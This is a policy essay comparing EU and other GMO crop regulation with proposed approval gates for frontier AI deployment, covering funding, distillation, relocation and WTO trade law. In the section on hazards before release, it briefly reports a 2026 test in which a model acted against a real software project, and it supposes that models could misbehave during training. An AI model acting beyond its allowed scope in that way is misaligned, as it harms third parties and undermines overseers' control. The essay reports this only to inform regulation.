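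Blue and Hogan (2024) doubt that Asilomar was a good model. The Future of Life Institute followed that model for AI, with an invitation-only conference, a set of principles, and then a call for a pause. Blue and Hogan argue that the institute also copied the faults of a process run by experts. European shoppers refused foods that experts had cleared, which gives this criticism some force.

In the 1980s, American officials chose to regulate the applications of genetic engineering under existing laws instead of regulating the technique itself. Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised the FDA, discusses this choice with Sullivan and Microsoft's Daniel Kluttz in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast. Under this approach, a gene-edited medicine goes to the drug regulator. The process is stricter for less familiar products. A new drug needs approval before sale, while a food much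 like existing ones can go on sale with notice, and the regulator can remove it if a problem appears. Kluttz says his office treats AI in the same way.

Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in rules that do not restrict the underlying models. The approach suits a tool with one purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the developer cannot list the uses in advance and a user can ask for a recipe and then for help with hacking. Even in biotechnology, the approach left gaps. Charo recalls that American agencies took a while to agree on who was responsible for mosquitoes edited so that they cannot spread dengue fever. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper, examines whether existing laws can handle some of AI's risks too, based on the cases of commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet.

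Two Australian legal scholars, Powles and Yusoff, favor copying their country's gene technology regulator for AI. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, they praise the regulator for having safety as its single mission, taking advice from a technical committee and an ethics committee, and consulting the public before any release. They argue that regulating a technology until it has a record of harmless use does not stop innovation but "saves it". Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* sets out the law in detail with AI in healthcare in mind. The Gene Technology Act 2000 forbids every "dealing" with a GMO unless it falls under a licence, an exemption, a low-risk notification or an emergency provision, and the regulator never weighs economic benefits.

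The Australian law covers research as well as release because it counts making, breeding and possessing a GMO as regulated "dealings". An AI law modelled on it would cover training and internal use. But Australia's experience does not show that insulating the regulator from politics is enough, since several states banned GM oilseed rape for years despite the national regulator's clearance. The EU also has independent scientists, at EFSA, and its governments declined to act on their opinions.

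Analogies like these can be useful even when the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons and found that such comparisons can supply concepts, warnings and ideas for policy. But to support a forecast about AI, each cause that shaped the outcome for crops has to apply to AI too.

### Sales pay for the research

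European companies cancelled research on crops they could not sell, while public laboratories cut back less. Frontier AI research is mostly private and depends on sales. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to a securities filing (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Most of the revenue came from customers' use of the models, which Anthropic charges for by the amount of data processed (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan depends on much larger sales.

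Anthropic could survive a closed market for a while. Its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter level, and those expenses would shrink if it had no customers to serve. But it would be unlikely to keep training ever larger models with only those funds.

A gate on new models would do less damage than that, because older models would stay on sale. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models in June 2026, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. He also expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but it lasted about four weeks. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, and its operating expenses grew by 65 per cent. Growth had been much faster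 the quarter before, and the suspension may have contributed to the slowdown.

A longer delay would hurt a developer less if its rivals had to wait too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $5 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month more than its predecessor until rivals overtake it after ten months. If the developer releases the model at once, it makes a profit of $5 billion. If a review holds the model back for six months while rivals carry on, it has only four months before they overtake it and the project loses $1 billion, so the company would not train it. If the review delays all the rivals equally, the developer still gets its ten months, but later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that costs it less than $0.5 billion.

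The crop finding on funding therefore applies to AI, and public money is a weaker substitute for private money than it was in plant science. Switzerland sustained its field research on GM plants with a 12-million-franc programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that if current trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and use five gigawatts of power. No university could pay for a training run of that size.

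### Where a developer could go

Seed companies that gave up on Europe could sell elsewhere. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives the GM area in 2024 as 75.4 million hectares in the United States, 67.9 million in Brazil, 23.8 million in Argentina and 11.7 million in Canada, together nearly nine-tenths of the world total. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business, other companies redirected their products, and many public laboratories went on working without field trials. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from an American think tank critical of EU rules, overstates these changes when it says that the industry moved most of its assets and activities to the Americas and that European academic laboratories abandoned the field.

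A European block on AI deployment would put developers in much the same position as the seed companies, with one large market closed and others open. Little frontier research would leave Europe, because most leading Western laboratories are already in the United States. The block would mainly affect European users, who would wait longer for products or do without.

An American gate on deployment would close the developers' home market, and moving abroad would not reopen it, because a rule on sales applies to foreign sellers too. BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, but that did not get its potatoes into European fields. An AI company also has less reason than a crop developer to be near its customers, because it can reach them over the internet. Moving is also expensive. A trained model is only data, but making one takes costly equipment and a great deal of electricity,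 and a company with $895 billion of commitments cannot easily start again elsewhere. A rule on training or internal use would create a stronger motive to leave, because a company could escape it by doing the work abroad.

Blocking deployment can drive customers away even if companies stay. Vermeer cites evidence that American software companies lost market share because of export limits on encryption, which lasted into the 1990s and did not apply to their foreign competitors. Something similar could happen in AI. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models that anyone can download. If Washington held American models back for long, more developers would probably build on Chinese ones.

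### Hazards before release

Most of the harm a GM crop might do starts outdoors. A plant in a greenhouse cannot breed resistant weeds or cross with wild beet, so a rule that keeps it there works well, apart from leaks such as the American rice and the orange petunias. An AI model can do harm as soon as its developers connect it to other computers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, a model acted against a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. A model could also misbehave during training, or while it helps its developer build the next one, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent that.

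The EU controlled laboratory hazards through separate rules on contained use, never through market approval. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that safety rules need not cost a country its technological lead, credits the containment levels that followed Asilomar with decades of research without a documented public health incident. It also claims that early biotechnology rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that kept to them. That may be true of laboratory rules, but it is not true of Europe's rules on release, under which field trials nearly disappeared.

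Other dangerous industries also have rules for the stage before sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of their own models, points out that in the United States a company needs an experimental certificate to test a new aircraft and a permit to build a test reactor. AI developers face much lighter duties at that stage. Containment rules for AI would be hard to write, because a biologist knows roughly how dangerous a microbe is before modifying it, while a developer learns what a model can do only by training it.

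Requiring approval before release can even prolong the time an AI model is used only inside the company that developed it, which the requirement does not cover. A modified potato awaiting approval sits in a cold store, but a developer can keep using a withheld model, with only its own staff watching. The EU's success in keeping the risks of planting out of its own fields is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a similar requirement would remove for AI.

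### Copying a released model

A rival can partly copy a released model without stealing anything, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of leading American models, partly to make up for American limits on chip sales. Distillation could undercut those limits because it lets Chinese developers build on the abilities of their American rivals, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

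A model that nobody outside the company can query is much harder to distil, so blocking deployment would slow the spread of its abilities for as long as the block lasted. Nobody defended the EU's crop rules by arguing that they hindered copying. Where they did hinder it, they hurt Europe, because its breeders grew wary of crossing foreign varieties into their own lines.

Copying also affects the economic case for waiting, which holds only if releasing something does damage that withdrawing it would not stop. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download, any more than they can recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. Distillation leaves models on company servers in between, because switching one off does not delete the rival models trained on its outputs. The case for waiting is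 therefore strongest for downloadable models.

Delaying AI deployment would gain time but little else. Vermeer warns policymakers against any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried officials most could still get it. Even so, the crop record understates what blocking AI deployment could achieve, because it shows no comparable benefit from delay.

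### Failures that only wide use reveals

Weeds resistant to glyphosate spread after years of spraying on millions of hectares, and a three-season trial on a small plot would not have detected them. AI models also fail in ways their testers did not foresee, since millions of users try things a test team would not. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can record failures as they occur, so it can learn about them in weeks, whereas farmers and weed scientists needed years. It can also correct the model for everyone at once.

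Anyone who waits for evidence from deployment needs someone else to deploy first. Europe could learn from farms in the Americas, except on local questions such as the effects on wild beet. It would learn even more from AI deployed in the United States, because software behaves much the same in Europe as it does there, though American use might not reveal failures in smaller European languages.

The United States has no comparable country to watch. If it held back the strongest AI models, similar models might not be released anywhere. In the hypothetical example, officials deciding whether to approve a risky crop had enough evidence to do so after seven harmless years of planting abroad. Without that planting, their calculation would have given the same result every year, and they would have waited forever.

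The EU's step-by-step principle offers a way round this, because a developer can release a model to a limited group first. Anthropic did something similar in April when it shared Mythos with selected partners. As with field trials, the weakness is that the chosen partners are careful and have agreed to terms, while the general public includes people who are neither careful nor honest. Charo's rule of thumb would help decide which models need this step. A model slightly better than those already on sale could be released with notice, while one with a new kind of ability would start with a small group.

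### Using a model without selling it

A seed company earns nothing from a seed it may not sell, but an AI developer can use a withheld model for its own software and research, as OpenAI's staff could with GPT-4 before its release. A required review before release therefore discourages AI developers less than it did seed companies. In the invented example, the six-month review turned a $5 billion profit into a $1 billion loss. If using the model in-house during the review were worth $2 billion to the company, it would make $1 billion overall and would still train the model.

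However, few would share the gains. When a government blocks a model, the developer and any partners it chooses keep an advantage over everyone else, and a long delay widens it. The seed company, by contrast, lost along with the farmers when the EU blocked a maize. An AI developer could also sell what the blocked model produces, such as software or designs for new drugs, much as European shops sold meat from animals raised on GM feed. The Commission's guidance on the AI Act would count only some of this as placing the model on the market.

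Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models, and internal use would not replace it. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could hold a model back for longer. A gate on deployment would therefore favour large companies with other businesses, just as the cost of European approvals favoured multinational seed companies over small breeders.

### The case for a gate and the case against it

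The best argument for a gate on AI is that nobody can take back some abilities once they have spread. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the maintainers of important software get it a few weeks early, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals have the same tool. Waiting then has a purpose and an end date, which the European moratorium lacked. Little is lost if the main competitors all have to wait, and the size of the equipment makes it hard to train a frontier model in secret. Supporters can also point out that Europe's worst problems came from governments that would not decide. A regulator with published tests and a firm deadline might avoid those problems, although the American reviews of 2026 have had a deadline but no published tests.

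Opponents can reply that restrictions on deployment tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. The Swiss parliament kept extending its ban on growing GM crops after the research it had been waiting for came back favourable. The average wait for an EU crop approval is nearly five years. An AI model is out of date within months, so even a fraction of that wait would amount to a refusal.

They can also point to what the public would lose. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that speculative worries would limit AI's development and adoption, and that governments should target specific problems as they arise. That advice works for harms that can be fixed afterwards, but not for harms that spread. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* estimates that keeping the old GMO rules for gene-edited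 crops would have cost the EU between €171 billion and €335 billion a year, or over €3 trillion in a decade. The lower figure adds up to only €1.7 trillion over ten years, so the decade total assumes either losses near the top of the range or fast growth. The estimate is also an advocate's forecast about crops that hardly anyone has grown. But AI has many more uses than gene-edited wheat, and the loss from a long delay could be large even if such estimates are several times too high.

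The most serious objection to blocking a model's release is that the developer can still use the model while everyone else is denied its benefits. How serious this is depends on how much of the danger arises before release, which nobody has measured. If hardly any does, briefly blocking the release of the most capable models is worthwhile. The July 2026 test suggests that too much of the danger arises before release to ignore, and the EU's rules on contained use are a better guide to handling that part than its market approvals.

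## How trade law would treat a deployment gate for AI

Suppose a country bans offering a frontier AI model to the public until a national agency has tested and approved it. The law covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The agency may inspect a model's weights and has no deadline for deciding. Research and internal use need no approval. Foreign developers would have to wait to sell their models there, and their governments might complain to the WTO, as three governments did over the EU's moratorium on GMOs.

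### Why the rules from the GMO case would mostly not apply

The WTO panel decided the GMO case under the SPS Agreement, which covers only measures against the dangers listed in its Annex A. These are pests, diseases spread by animals or plants, and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and feed. GM crops fitted the list partly because a modified plant that grows where nobody wants it can count as a pest. The list does not cover the danger from an AI model that helps someone break into a bank. The agreement might still apply to a few narrow AI rules, such as a requirement to approve software that checks meat for contamination.

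The country would therefore not have to base its gate on a scientific risk assessment, which the national bans on GMOs lacked. But it also could not rely on the SPS Agreement's express permission to act provisionally while evidence is insufficient. It would have to defend the gate under the WTO's general rules on goods and services.

### Whether a model is a good or a service

The WTO's main rules on goods cover every product, while its duty to open a services market binds a country only for the services it lists in its schedule. Sekine (2024), a University of Tokyo working paper on the AI Act, concludes that AI can be a good or a service. A model inside a car or a robot crosses the border as part of a good, while a chatbot run from a foreign server is a service. Products that can be supplied either way are harder to classify. Sekine's example is car navigation, which people can buy as a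 device or as a phone app, and a downloadable model raises the same problem.

The EU sides with the countries that want the services agreement to cover electronic products, even those that could also be sold as physical goods. Yet it wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law and notified the draft in November 2021 to the WTO committee on technical rules for goods. A country challenging the hypothetical gate would probably invoke the rules for both goods and services. The services rules would matter more, because most people use frontier models over the internet.

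### The rules on technical barriers

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules on product characteristics, called technical regulations, and procedures for checking compliance. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) argues that the AI Act meets the definition of a technical regulation. There is some doubt about whether the definition covers requirements on how a company built its model, such as rules on training data. In a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that a production method counts only if it has a sufficient link to the product's characteristics. A later panel, on EU rules for palm-oil fuel, accepted that being "renewable" was a characteristic, so being "high-risk" might be one too.

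If the agreement applies, the gate must not treat imports worse than similar domestic products. The United States lost a case on this point in 2012 because it had banned clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, most of which were domestic. The Appellate Body held that a rule may burden imports more heavily if the heavier burden comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction, and that the American reasons for exempting menthol did not qualify. A threshold for AI models could therefore be lawful even if it caught only foreign models, provided it tracked danger. A threshold set just above the country's own best model would resemble the menthol exemption.

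The gate must also restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective. The complainant has to show that it restricts trade more than that, usually by naming a less restrictive measure that would protect people equally well. For a model on the developer's own servers, the complainant could suggest that the company give notice, launch, and withdraw the model if a problem appears. That alternative fails for downloadable models, which nobody can recall, so the gate is easier to defend for them. But many of the largest developers do not offer their strongest models for download.

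A security purpose would not take the gate outside the agreement. India once argued that its own technical rules fell outside it because they served security, according to *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of complaints about digital trade in WTO committees. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective, so rules with that purpose still have to pass the necessity test.

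Governments must normally base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI since 2017, but there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The country would therefore have no standard to base its rule on and could not claim the presumption.

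The approval procedure has rules of its own. Ko (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, a Korean trade official's analysis of the AI Act, sets them out:

- The authority must finish as quickly as possible and publish its normal processing time, or tell an applicant who asks how long to expect.
- It may demand only the information it needs, and must protect foreign companies' secrets as well as domestic ones.
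- Its checks may be no stricter than it needs for "adequate confidence" that a product complies, and a greater danger justifies stricter checks.

The imagined law sets no deadline, so it could face the same complaint as the EU's moratorium. The TBT duty to act quickly would apply, though the SPS duty to avoid undue delay would not. Ko adds that these rules assume a fixed product, whereas a machine-learning system may behave differently after certification. A complainant could therefore argue that a long test before release provides little confidence.

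### The rules on services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) bars a country from limiting the number of suppliers in a sector it has opened without reservation. The EU and the United States both made commitments on computer services in the 1990s, and WTO panels have not limited old commitments to the technology that existed when they were made. Still, lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that drafts contracts is a computer service or a legal service.

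The leading case is a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda about American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a complete ban on supplying a service from abroad amounts to a quota of zero, which breaks the market-access rule even if the law sets no number. Sekine thinks the AI Act could break the same rule when it keeps an AI service off the European market.

On paper, an approval requirement is different from a ban. The gambling panel distinguished limits on quantity from standards of quality, and a gate that approves every model that passes a test is a standard of quality. But if the agency approves nothing for five years, the gate is hard to distinguish from a ban. If GMOs had been services, the EU's moratorium would have been vulnerable to the argument that it was in effect a ban.

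Quality standards fall under the GATS article on domestic regulation, which requires an authority to decide within a reasonable time after receiving a complete application and restricts standards that are more burdensome than necessary. In 2021, about 70 WTO members, including the EU, the United States and China, agreed on more detailed rules for the licensing of services, covering objective criteria and processing times.

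A gate that breaks these rules can still be lawful under the exceptions in Article XIV, which include public morals, public order, health, safety and privacy. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Panels let each country decide what its morals and public order require, but they examine whether the measure is necessary. To do this, they weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, then look for a less restrictive alternative. The country defending the gate carries the main burden of proof, unlike under the TBT Agreement.

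In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost, because it could not show that it enforced the ban equally against American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A country would have the same difficulty defending a deployment gate if it let its national AI champion run a public "pilot" while foreign models awaited approval.

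The separate security exception allows action in war "or other emergency in international relations", but a 2019 panel on Russian transit restrictions held that ordinary political or economic differences do not qualify. Sekine concludes that the exception would hardly cover the AI Act in peacetime, though it might cover AI services supplied to the military. Distrust of China would not by itself justify a ban on Chinese models under this exception.

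### Source code and model weights

Many newer trade agreements contain a clause that could stop the agency from inspecting models. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) explains that in this clause governments promise not to demand "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing or selling software from a partner country. Companies wanted the clause because some governments had asked for code as a condition of entering their markets, and might pass it to local rivals.

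Weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense, because training produces them, whereas programmers write source code. But the clauses predate this question, and a developer could argue that weights serve the same function as code in other software. That argument is stronger under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which also protects algorithms expressed in source code.

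The exceptions also differ. The North American agreement lets a regulator see code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. TACD, a group of American and European consumer organisations, calls such exemptions narrow and case-by-case, and it is unclear whether they would cover routine inspection of every new model. Newer EU agreements give regulators more room. The clause in the EU–UK agreement, reproduced in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, is subject to general and security exceptions. It also lets regulators that protect users' safety online demand code, a provision that fits a chatbot that harms its users better than a model that helps a terrorist. Priliadi (2025) sees a general shift from blanket prohibitions towards clauses with regulatory exceptions.

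Campaigners think the exceptions are too weak. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) argues that a ban on demands for code could shield harmful practices from scrutiny, and Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, warned that it would weaken accountability for algorithms. There is some evidence that the clauses affect legislation. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, internal Commission documents that Irion obtained show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict authorities' access to code under the AI Act.

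The source-code clauses protect only companies from partner countries. The EU and the United States have no such agreement, so OpenAI could not invoke a clause directly against a European inspector. A gate in Canada, Mexico or Japan would face the problem, because all three have agreed source-code clauses with the United States. The agency could largely avoid it by testing a model through the developer's ordinary interface and asking for weights only when those tests cannot answer a safety question.

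### What a complaint could achieve

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which prevents the WTO from adopting the panel's report or authorising retaliation. The EU and China, but not the United States, belong to a group of members that use arbitration for appeals instead, so a Chinese case against a European gate could reach a binding ruling.

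Dispute settlement is also far too slow to get a particular model to market. The GMO panel took three years to report. A complaint could still create pressure to change the rule itself, and an unadopted report might help in negotiations.

Governments can also question each other's rules in WTO committees, usually while the rules are still drafts. China did this with the AI Act in March 2022, calling the definition of an AI system too broad and objecting to letting authorities see source code. It later questioned the conformity checks and the size of the fines. The EU answered that its definition drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that authorities would see code only after a reasoned request. Lachmann finds that the exchange clarified the EU's position but gave China little influence over the law.

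Lachmann counts 47 concerns about digital rules raised in the TBT committee by the summer of 2025. The EU had to answer 16, 14 from China and two from the United States. None had become a formal dispute. Lachmann suggests that, besides the missing Appellate Body, one reason is that a complainant may want to keep similar rules itself. China requires a security assessment before many chatbots can open to its public, so it would be attacking its own system if it argued that requiring approval is unlawful in principle.

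### American pressure outside the WTO

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States impose tariffs, without a WTO ruling, on countries whose practices it finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". The United States could make such a finding about a deployment gate even if the gate complied with every WTO rule.

In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, the main text between the two sides, the EU and the United States committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees. The statement does not define "unjustified" or mention the AI Act. Four days later, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European service companies that could face restrictions in return, including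 the French AI developer Mistral.

The threats grew in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on European countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, 25 members of Congress urged him to act against EU tech rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, its law on online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

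These complaints are about fines, taxes and platform rules, with the AI Act at most in the background. The 15 per cent tariff on EU goods that American officials proposed in November is based on manufacturing practices instead, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Still, a European agency that held back an American model for months would give the United States a much clearer grievance than a documentation duty does. Retaliation could also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, as it did when the United States put tariffs on unrelated European goods during the dispute over hormone-treated beef.

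### Whether the AI Act breaks trade law

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and Soprana examines how these bans may conflict with WTO rules. Under the reasoning of the gambling case, each ban is arguably a quota of zero for the service it covers. Ko also sees considerable potential for conflict in the Act's conformity checks. The Act could also discriminate in practice without mentioning nationality, a possibility that Sekine notes but sets aside.

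Sekine nevertheless concludes that the EU could defend the Act as consistent with WTO law. The Act's aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights fit the GATS exceptions, and it applies equally to European and foreign companies. It also leaves companies some freedom in how they manage risks. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, which is among the least restrictive methods a government could choose. Sekine's reservation is that the EU would have to show its rules are necessary, meaning that they contribute enough to safety to justify keeping products off the market.

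The defence looks stronger, mainly because the Act blocks so little. The hypothetical gate would block every frontier model by default, so a panel would require much stronger evidence to justify it.

### Designing a gate that would survive a complaint

The country could lower its legal risk a good deal without giving up the gate:

- It could set a short deadline, such as 30 days from a complete application, after which the developer may launch unless the agency has refused with written reasons. The deadlines in the EU's GMO law did not force a decision in this way.
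- It could publish the dangers it tests for and the results that would lead to refusal. The exact test questions can stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.
- It could apply the same threshold, queue and tests to domestic models, including any that the government itself builds for the public.
- It could publish a risk assessment that names the harms it expects and explains why notice and later withdrawal would not prevent them. The TBT and services rules do not strictly require one, but it would be the best evidence of necessity.
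- It could send the draft to the WTO and leave at least six months between publishing the final rules and applying them.

Exempting research makes the gate less restrictive than a ban on development, which helps a government argue that the gate is necessary. But if the same danger arises in the exempt laboratories and no other rule covers them, a complainant can argue that the gate protects too little to be necessary.
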